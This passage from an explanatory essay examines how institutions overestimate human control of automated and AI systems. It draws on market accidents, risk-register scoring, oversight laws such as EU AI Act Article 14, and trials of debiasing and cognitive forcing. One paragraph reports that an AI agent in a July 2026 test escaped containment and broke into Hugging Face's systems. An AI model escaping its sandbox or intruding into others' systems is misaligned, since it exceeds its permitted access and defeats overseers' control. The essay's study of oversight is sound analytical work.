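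Access to independent information fits the outcomes better. The people who stopped a false alarm or a bad operation had other information to check it against: the satellites' own data in 1979, the radars that detected nothing in 1983, and the original intelligence on the ship. The crew that shot down the Tornado had only the software's classification and a missing signal. At Minab the decisive information existed but was in the wrong tool. The *Vincennes* is the exception, because correct data was available and the crew misread it. Eight cases chosen for their prominence cannot establish a rule, but they are consistent with the engineering practice of not counting a second check that relies on the same information as the first.

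Extra time helps mainly when people can use it to make such a comparison. Officers at NORAD managed it in six minutes because they knew where to look. At Minab, the analyst's correction never reached the people who chose the targets, even though seven years were available.

The consequences of refusing also differed, and this may explain as much as the other three. A NORAD officer who waited a few minutes for confirmation lost some of the time available for a response. The Patriot crew and the *Vincennes* captain thought they themselves would die if they waited and were wrong. At Minab, removing one doubtful target from a list of 1,000 would have had very little effect on the campaign, so a working check would have been easiest to justify there.

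## Financial case histories

Exchanges record the time, price and size of every trade, so investigators can follow a market accident almost second by second. Investigators of military accidents, by contrast, often depend on people's memories and on whatever the armed forces choose to release. American officials used trading records to study the stock-market crash of 1987, the "flash crash" of 2010 and the sudden losses of the broker Knight Capital in 2012. In each case, firms used a fixed rule or a computer program to decide what to trade. None of these rules or programs was AI in the modern sense, but the firms faced the same problem of stopping an automated process that had gone wrong.

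### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by 22.6%. Its largest one-day fall in the crash of 1929 was 12.8%. The Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) attributed much of the speed of the 1987 fall to a few institutions that sold regardless of price. Many of them were following a strategy called portfolio insurance.

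Despite its name, portfolio insurance involves no insurer. It is a rule for selling stocks as prices fall and buying them as prices rise, so that a fund can gain in a good market and limit its losses in a bad one. The firms that sold the strategy used models based on option pricing, but a simpler rule works in much the same way. Suppose a fund worth $100 million wants to avoid falling below $80 million, and always aims to hold

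stocks = 3 × (value of the fund − $80 million)

The fund starts with $60 million in stocks and $40 million in cash. The table shows what happens if prices fall by 10%, and then by another 10% before the fund can sell anything.

| $ million | Stocks held | Cash | Value of the fund | Stocks the rule allows | Amount to sell |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 60.0 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| After the first fall | 54.0 | 40.0 | 94.0 | 42.0 | 12.0 |
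| After the second fall | 48.6 | 40.0 | 88.6 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

A single fund can easily sell $12 million of stocks. But a thousand such funds would hold $60 billion, the low end of the Task Force's range for the assets under portfolio insurance in October 1987. After the first fall, they would together need to sell $12 billion. If they could not find enough buyers, their selling might cause the second fall, after which they would need to sell $22.8 billion. Each fund's control over its losses therefore depended on other funds not selling at the same time.

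By the close on Friday 16 October 1987, the market had fallen about 10% in three days. Portfolio insurers' models required at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly, and over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70% of its remaining stocks on Monday. Other traders could see that the insurers had fallen behind, so they sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. On Monday the insurers sold nearly $6 billion of stocks and stock-index futures (contracts whose value follows an index), still only a small part of what their models required.

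The Task Force wrote of an "illusion of liquidity". Investors had always found enough buyers for their normal sales, and this encouraged the insurers to adopt a strategy that needed far more buyers than the market had. In effect, the insurers had an illusion of control, because they overestimated how much they could limit their losses by selling.

That belief also seems to have led them to take more risk. According to the Task Force, pension funds that adopted portfolio insurance typically put more money into stocks as the market rose, because they expected to be able to get out quickly. Assets under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled during 1987. This is unusually direct evidence from real institutions for the third step of the argument, but a rising market attracts investors anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra investment was due to the insurance.

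Portfolio insurance was not the only cause of the crash. The decline began with poor trade figures and a proposal to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. London's main index was down 10% by midday on Monday, before the American exchanges opened. Portfolio insurers accounted for only about a seventh of the $41 billion of stocks and futures traded that day on the main exchanges, though sellers who ignore price can have a large effect on it.

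On Tuesday the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the insurers did most of their selling, suspended trading in stock-index futures for 50 minutes. The Dow rose 125 points in about 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures trading resumed. Companies were also announcing share buybacks, so the halt may not explain the whole recovery. The Task Force recommended coordinated circuit breakers across exchanges, meaning price limits and trading halts that take effect when a market moves too far.

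### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their joint report.

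Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index, had far fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, using an algorithm that targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. For an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

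The algorithm sold faster as trading volume rose, treating high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

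Individual stocks then had their own crisis. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that people could check what was happening. Staff had to consider whether the prices were real, how much their firm had already lost and whether the exchanges might later cancel its trades. Many firms reduced their trading or withdrew, which was a reasonable precaution for each firm, but their combined withdrawal left some stocks with almost no buyers. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

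The exchange's pause stopped buying and selling at the same time, whereas a firm that paused its own trading withdrew its offers to buy while everyone else's orders to sell remained. The people who took over from the computers could limit their own firm's losses, as intended, but had little control over the effect on the market when other firms did the same.

Some people in the industry doubted that the mutual fund's sale had caused the crash, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. The timing gives their doubts some support, because the algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold most of the rest in the next six minutes, while prices were rising. The sale may have been dangerous only because so few buyers were left when it began. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's detailed trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the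 crash and had traded as they had on the three previous days.

The flash crash of May 2010 did not trigger any of the market-wide circuit breakers that the United States already had. Within weeks the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual stocks, which paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest American brokers and handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks. It lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it installed software incorrectly. The fullest official account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

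Knight was updating its order router, a program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The update reused a setting that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012 a technician failed to copy the new software to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

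At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began sending a group of staff emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without keeping track of how many shares it had already bought or sold. Over about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold but did not own.

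At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the system could not match to an order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account but had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, and it did not display the limit or raise an alarm when the account exceeded it. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where a position had come from.

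They tried to repair the router while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Staff had misunderstood the cause, but they could have disconnected the whole router without knowing which server was at fault. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

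Reviewers can have a lot to lose and still lack the means to control a fault. Unlike the testers in Anthropic's experiment, Knight's staff were trying to save their own firm, whose eventual loss averaged about $10 million for every minute the fault continued. They had every reason to act, but they had no procedure or working limit.

### How the Market Access Rule applied

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. It adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and firms had to comply with its main requirements from July 2011, more than a year before Knight's losses. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset limits. Brokers must review the effectiveness of these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply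 with the rule.

Knight had several checks on orders before they reached the router. The SEC found these inadequate because the router itself could create errors, and Knight did not compare the orders leaving it with those that had entered. Knight's monitoring screen did not satisfy the rule either, because it showed positions only after trades had taken place and so could not stop an order from going out.

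Knight had also reviewed its own controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. Its compliance staff had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether some of the firm's written procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed.

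In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC considered the certificate defective because a firm can have processes for compliance without its controls being compliant. The wording was an accident, and the chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements believed Knight met the requirements.

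These findings are some of the best evidence for the fifth step of the argument, that institutions carry a mistaken belief about control into their assessments. Military inquiries seldom record so clearly what senior people believed before an accident. But the belief recorded here is that the firm complied with a rule, and Knight's managers may never have asked themselves whether their staff could stop a runaway router.

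In October 2011, a trading desk at Knight Capital accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The order also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC was judging in hindsight, and a missed server is much easier to find once one knows to look for it. The criticism that the limit was not connected to the orders is stronger, because that gap would have mattered whatever had caused the error.

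### Controls that work before anyone notices

Returning these decisions to people would have its own drawbacks. The SEC acknowledges in the Knight order that automated trading has made execution faster and lowered some costs for investors. People also could not handle all the trading. During the flash crash, some firms went back to trading by hand but could cover only some of their usual stocks, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

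A circuit breaker keeps the automation and removes the need for someone to notice a problem and work out its cause. At Knight, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million could have acted within about a second. Knight already used a similar control in one of its trading groups, where certain strategies shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

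An automatic control can still give a false sense of safety. Portfolio insurance was meant to limit losses automatically, without anyone having to judge the market, but in 1987 it added to the fall. In 2010, firms' automatic pauses helped drive some prices to a penny. Both controls worked well enough for one firm acting alone, so testing at a single firm would probably not have revealed a problem. A limit set too low will also stop legitimate business on a busy day.

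Unlike air-defence crews, exchanges can stop everyone at once. A five-second pause does traders very little harm, but a crew that thinks a missile is approaching cannot delay its arrival. Exchanges can also cancel some mistaken trades afterwards. The success of circuit breakers in markets is therefore weak evidence that a similar pause would work in combat.

Financial records are better than military ones for establishing what happened and when. They also include smaller failures, such as Knight's loss in 2011, that an armed force might never make public. But the best-known financial cases are also a biased sample, because usually only large losses lead to an official inquiry. Even complete trading records don't settle every question of cause, as the disagreement over the flash crash shows.

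### Human review of AI in finance

In the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. The UK government still relies on the 2024 figure in its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, but says the two regulators are conducting a new survey. It expects AI to improve fraud detection and give customers more personal financial support.

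Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that firms in the 2024 survey said 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, and classed 24% of those as semi-autonomous. These figures show how firms divide decisions between people and machines, but not how many errors the people catch.

Outside suppliers provided a third of the AI applications in the survey, up from 17% in 2022, and the three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those named. If many banks use the same model, they may respond to a shock in the same way, as the portfolio insurers did. A bank that tested its reviewers only on its own cases would not detect this risk. The survey does not show that banks have responded this way, and they can use the same model for very different purposes.

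Some firms have begun to doubt that human review can keep up. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported in February that industry participants had told the Bank of England that generative AI and AI agents moving into core processes were straining their usual methods of validation and control. These are opinions rather than measurements, and firms that find approval steps expensive have a reason to call them outdated. But they also have a reason to assure their regulator that their controls work, which makes the admission more credible.

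Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. In April, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* and wrote that the Bank was acting proactively.

Banks are better placed than most organisations to measure what their reviewers catch. They can check which of the payments and loans a reviewer approved later turned out to be fraudulent or went unpaid. Wrong refusals are harder to count, because a bank seldom learns whether a customer it turned away would have repaid.

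## How institutions write human control into risk assessments

Banks can use the bad loans and payments their reviewers approved to estimate how often reviewers catch bad ones. Institutions without such an estimate have to judge their reviewers some other way, and their risk forms, policies and laws show what they assume. These documents are imperfect evidence of what officials believe, because an official can write that a person controls an AI system without believing it.

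### From inherent to residual risk

Many organisations keep a risk register, a table with a row for each thing that could go wrong. Each row has an owner, the manager responsible for that risk. The owner first scores the inherent risk, which is the risk with no safeguards, often by rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. She then lists the safeguards, rates how strong they are, and lowers the score to get the residual risk. If the residual risk is below the limit set by senior managers, the project can go ahead.

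Suppose the finance ministry scores likelihood as 5 for daily, 4 for weekly, 3 for monthly, 2 for yearly and 1 for anything rarer. Without a reviewer, the system would freeze six innocent people's accounts a day, so the likelihood is 5. The owner rates the impact at 3, which gives an inherent score of 5 × 3 = 15, or "high". She calls the official's approval a strong safeguard and takes three points off the likelihood, so the residual score is 2 × 3 = 6, or "low".

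To justify those three points, the official would have to catch 99.93% of the wrong orders. Six a day is 1,500 in a year of 250 working days, and only one a year could get through. She catches one in six, which leaves 1,250 a year and a likelihood of 5. Even a catch rate of 90%, the most that the fuel-storage guidance allows for an alarm and its operator, would leave 150 a year, or about three a week. That would lower the likelihood by one point, for a residual score of 12. The form did not require a percentage, so the ministry could have claimed the three points without anyone there believing the 99.93%.

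### How the rating goes wrong

The owner usually knows the process best, which is a good reason to ask her. But she often also wants the system approved, and a lower risk score makes approval easier. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives a rule for AI agents that whatever proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. The same rule would stop a manager who proposes a system from being the only one to rate its safeguards. An owner who wants a larger budget, however, has a reason to overstate the risk.

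A form that records only whether there is a human in the loop causes a different error. The answer is "yes" both for a reviewer who has two minutes and a summary and for one who has an afternoon and the bank records.

Technical safeguards can have the same problem. In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that some tests its staff believed to be isolated were connected to real systems. DeBardeleben describes a separate OpenAI test in July 2026 whose containment also failed, and the AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions over several days. A risk register that listed the test environment as isolated would have been wrong in both cases, and a reviewer who relied on that entry would have had little reason to watch closely.

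The scoring method can also hide an assumption about how safeguards fail. On the ministry's scale, each point of likelihood represents a fourfold to twelvefold change in frequency. When an owner subtracts one point for the official, another for the official's supervisor and a third for a monthly audit, she is in effect multiplying their failure rates. That is correct only if the three miss errors independently, and she may not realise she has assumed this because all she did was subtract points.

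### What a quiet period proves

An owner may also lower the likelihood because nothing has gone wrong so far. Suppose an AI system has made 1,000 independent decisions with no failures. If each decision fails with probability *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^1000. The highest failure rate that would still produce it at least one time in 20 is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

After 1,000 decisions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. An organisation with this record could therefore delegate a million more decisions and have around 3,000 failures without contradicting it. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 decisions are too few to establish that. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions, so ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 decisions without a failure.

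The calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. If the organisation learns of only 40% of its failures, a clean record limits the rate of noticed failures to 0.3%, but the full rate could be as high as 0.75%, or 7,500 in a million. If it notices failures only as often as the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped dangerous commands, the upper bound rises to about 2.2%. The ministry will probably hear from people whose accounts it has wrongly frozen, but it is much less likely to hear about a thief whose account the system failed to flag.

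Independence between decisions matters just as much. If the 1,000 decisions were made over 20 weeks, and a fault would have affected every decision in the week it occurred, the organisation has had only 20 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 14%.

NASA had a similarly short record before it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986. The shuttle had flown 24 times without such a loss, which is compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the risk at roughly one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000.

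The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this confidence had grown. Hot gas had been damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets since 1981, although the design allowed for no damage. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, found that it left a margin of safety, and accepted it. That damage then became the standard for judging the next flight. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". Unlike misreading a single near miss, it changes what the organisation considers acceptable. Engineers also counted on a second seal to back up the first, but the cold on the morning of the launch stiffened both.

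An approval step could weaken in the same way. If the ministry cuts the official's time from two minutes to one and no one complains, one minute becomes normal, and a later manager may see no harm in 30 seconds. The entry in the register would remain accurate because a person would still approve every order.

### What policies assume

Lawmakers have also relied on human reviewers without measuring what errors they catch. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 documents from around the world and sorted them by their main principle. The documents were 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about American tools that score criminal defendants or reports of child neglect.

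| Principle | Documents | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person makes the final decision in high-impact cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Green objects to the first group because, read literally, almost any human involvement exempts a decision from its rules. This gives agencies an incentive to add a reviewer who approves everything. Courts can close part of this gap. In December 2023, after Green's review, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judges looked at who had real authority over the loan,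 not just at the lender's formal right to decide.

None of the seven documents that require "meaningful" input gives a standard for recognising it. They suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider other relevant information. These conditions make reviewers more likely to catch errors, but an agency could meet all of them and still not know whether its reviewers do.

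Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores calls about possible child neglect, is the clearest example of an institution crediting human discretion as a safeguard in advance. The county's human services department wrote in 2019 that the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. A study published the following year found that staff had overridden many of the algorithm's errors, so the department may have been largely right. Human discretion has been a less reliable safeguard elsewhere. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were, and American judges who depart from an algorithm's advice often do so by detaining people it recommended for release.

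Green concludes that these policies create a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. His evidence is weaker for the claim about adoption, because he did not study any agency's decision to adopt an algorithm and so could not show that a human-oversight rule had been decisive. His counts also do not describe all such policies, since he collected the documents through searches, news stories and academic articles. A quarter of the documents concern tools already under heavy public criticism, whose operators had good reason to stress human discretion. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a practitioner describes a similar false sense of security, complaining that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about AI once a person is looking it over.

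### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act, which regulates AI according to its risks, goes further than the policies Green reviewed. Its *Article 14* requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

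This is much better than a yes-or-no question, and it covers most of the factors that determine what share of errors reviewers catch. However, the article sets no catch rate and does not require anyone to measure one. A reviewer can be fully aware of automation bias and still miss most errors. A separate article on risk management requires a system's supplier to judge the system's residual risk acceptable, which the supplier can hardly do reliably without an estimate of the catch rate.

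For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If both look at the same blurred photograph, they may make the same mistake. Police, border and asylum authorities can be exempt where the second check is disproportionate under the law, although a false match in their work can have very serious consequences.

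Article 14 does not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, amendments adopted this year postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Companies that follow these standards are legally presumed to comply, so a standard requiring reviewers to face test errors would have a large effect in practice. By October, only one standard for high-risk systems had come out, and it covered quality management.

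### Human judgment over weapons

The AI Act does not cover military systems. The main U.S. policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and "appropriate" can mean different things for different weapons. The phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners prefer, is no more precise. Liu and Xu note in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that it has no generally accepted definition and is not part of international humanitarian law.

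The directive also sets requirements that engineers can test. Gallego (2026), a US senator, summarised them in a letter to the defence secretary, writing that weapons must work as intended, stay within geographical limits, allow an operator to terminate an engagement, and resist manipulation by an enemy. These requirements can reduce the number of errors that people have to catch.

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. An official told Army Recognition that the revision was "a clarification, not a major change" (*US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*). A larger change may follow, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The directive previously had no fixed revision schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Regular reviews could let the Pentagon tighten the rules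 as it learns from accidents, or loosen them a little each year in the way Vaughan described.

Gallego worried that a rushed update would cut testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He asked the Pentagon six questions about safeguards, allies and civilian harm. Even as a critic of the update, he did not ask how often operators catch a system's mistakes, a figure that would show whether human judgment works.

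In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not legally binding, does not define human control, and provides no way to check compliance. It is still useful as a public commitment against letting a machine order a launch. But it covers only the final decision, and by then AI could have determined much of what a president believes. A president could order a launch because of a false warning and still comply with the statement.

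### A company's code for its own models

Companies have begun to write similar commitments for AI itself. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) describes a draft code that ranks human control above a model's capability and the completion of its task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task that it can complete only by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

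If training on the code works, a stop command will be more likely to take effect, but someone must first notice that the model should stop. The code does not provide that detection, so a register that cited the code as evidence of human control would overstate that control.

### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who catches no errors can still be useful to an institution, because she can take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what the system did.

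In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Uber's main safeguard was the attention of an operator who was supposed to take over in an emergency but rarely had to act, and she had been looking at her phone. US safety investigators blamed her inattention, but they also criticised Uber's safety risk assessment and its failure to deal with the complacency that automation predictably causes. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

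Green argues that human-oversight policies encourage this, since agencies and vendors can point to the official who made the final decision. The Pentagon has taken a similar position on AI in war, stating in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human "has always been in the loop" and that the operator, not the software, is responsible. Holding an operator responsible for an error does not show that she could have caught it, even though somebody has to be responsible and software cannot be.

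### Do institutions believe what they write?

All of these documents also fit a more cynical explanation. Institutions may delegate to AI because it is fast, because rivals are doing it, or because a human approver limits their liability. They would then cite human control to justify a decision they made for other reasons, and nobody would have an illusion of control.

Parts of the record fit this quite well. Trump's order to revise the weapons directive refers to removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which is an argument about speed. NOTUS reports that the Pentagon had been pushing since January 2026 to become "AI-first". Some of the officers in Lushenko's research supported machine supervision they did not fully trust. An agency may also add a human reviewer to avoid the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions without believing that the reviewer will improve any decisions.

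DeBardeleben points out that liability affects an AI system only through the organisation that deploys it, which has to turn the threat of a lawsuit into controls before the system acts. A company that expects to pay for every error its reviewers miss has a good reason to find out how many they miss, but it may prefer not to know if it can pass the blame to them.

Other evidence supports the view that institutions sincerely believe their own assessments. Knight Capital's senior staff thought the firm's controls complied with the rules, and the firm lost a large sum because they were wrong. Vaughan considered the same cynical explanation for *Challenger*, that managers under pressure to launch had knowingly broken safety rules. After years of studying internal documents and interviews, she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules and believed the risk was acceptable. Schedule pressure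 still mattered, because it had shaped how much risk seemed acceptable to them.

Public documents alone can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same reassuring sentences. The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when belief has consequences.

| Evidence | If managers believe in the safeguard | If they only cite it |
|---|---|---|
| A test reveals a low catch rate | They delegate less or improve the review | They carry on, and may withhold the result |
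| Managers can win money by predicting the catch rate privately | Their predictions match the register | Their predictions are much lower |
| The organisation sets money aside for losses | The sum fits the residual risk in the register | The sum is much larger |
| A reviewer no longer brings any legal advantage | They keep her | They remove her |

Private predictions would probably be the most informative, because they take little effort and managers would make them before seeing the result. Reactions to a test are harder to interpret. Anthropic, for example, found that its testers stopped few dangerous commands, and replaced most approval requests with an automated check while letting the AI do as much as before. An organisation that took the result seriously might do that, but the change also suited a company that wanted faster software. Not testing at all proves very little, since people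 who are certain a safeguard works may see no need to test it.

Both explanations can be true of one institution. A vendor may know that reviewers miss most errors, a manager who needs the project may persuade herself otherwise, and the minister may believe the register. The minister's decision then depends on a mistaken belief, even if the vendor was insincere. But if the institution would have bought the system whatever the register's rating, correcting that rating would not change how much it delegates.

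Because the AI Act was delayed, researchers have until December 2027 to record how European companies review AI decisions in hiring and credit. They could then see what changes when Article 14 takes effect. Companies that already give reviewers time, records and test cases, with no legal duty to do so, probably think that reviewers matter. If a company waits until the week of the deadline to appoint its first reviewer, and assigns that person 240 cases a day, it is probably doing so to comply with the law.

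## Which countermeasures work

Giving reviewers more time and better records is a sensible start, but it may not help them catch more errors. A countermeasure can raise actual control, so that reviewers stop more of the serious errors, or correct perceived control, so that the institution knows how few they stop. An organisation that assumes its reviewers catch 95% of errors when they catch only 40% would benefit from either. However, correcting the belief prevents losses only once someone acts on it, for example by delegating less.

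### Teaching people to compare

The remedy with the largest trials is a school lesson about cause and effect. *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* (Barberia, Blanco and colleagues, 2013) tested it on 60 adolescents at a technology summer camp. Instructors gave them a small piece of ferrite, claimed it improved physical and mental abilities, and had them do puzzles and exercises while wearing it. The instructors then revealed the trick and explained that nobody had fairly compared performance with and without the ferrite. The session took about 80 minutes.

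The researchers measured the effect with a task much like the button and the light. Each participant played a doctor and decided which of 40 patients would get a medicine, but 75% of patients recovered whether or not they got it. On a scale from 0 to 100, adolescents who had taken the lesson rated this useless medicine at 31 on average, compared with 62 among those who had not yet taken it. Both groups rated a medicine that worked at about 70, so the lesson had not simply made people sceptical. Those who had taken the lesson also gave the useless medicine to 56% of patients instead of 75%, which left more untreated patients for comparison.

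*A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, a later study of undergraduates, points out that the test closely resembled the lesson. Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024) dealt with part of this problem in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*. They taught the lesson in 40 Spanish schools and tested 1,668 pupils. Judging by their figures, a randomly chosen pupil who had taken the lesson would rate the useless medicine lower than one who had not about 74% of the time (50% would mean no effect). Six months later, on a new task about mutating aliens, the figure was 63%, so about half of the effect had lasted.

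This is good evidence that people can learn to judge their own influence more accurately. But none of these pupils was overseeing a machine, and the lesson would not help the finance official recognise a wrong order, though it might lead her to ask what would have happened without her. The ministry can't freeze innocent people's accounts to give her a comparison, but it could record what the system proposed and what she changed, then investigate a random sample of both. This extension of the lesson is untested.

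### Making people think before they see the advice

Another approach is to delay the AI's advice until the person has had a chance to think. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions. The table shows how the 199 people in the analysis did when the AI was wrong.

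| | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, a gain in actual control, but people still did much worse than those who had never seen the AI's suggestion.

Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that when it was right, forcing lowered the share of right answers from about 72% to 67%. This drop could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters more for a more reliable system. With an AI that was wrong once in 100 decisions, the same rates would mean losing about 26 correct decisions for each error avoided. Forcing would then be worthwhile only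 if accepting a wrong suggestion did more than 26 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait before each of the finance official's 240 orders would add two hours a day. Participants found the forced versions more complex, and those who trusted and liked the AI more tended to perform worse. An organisation that used a satisfaction survey to choose between interfaces might therefore pick the one that helps users catch fewer errors.

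There is less evidence on current AI systems. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial from this year by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians received an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional reference materials, but physicians working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. The summary does not give the share of the AI's errors that physicians caught in each arrangement, which an overseer would need to know.

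### Practising with failures

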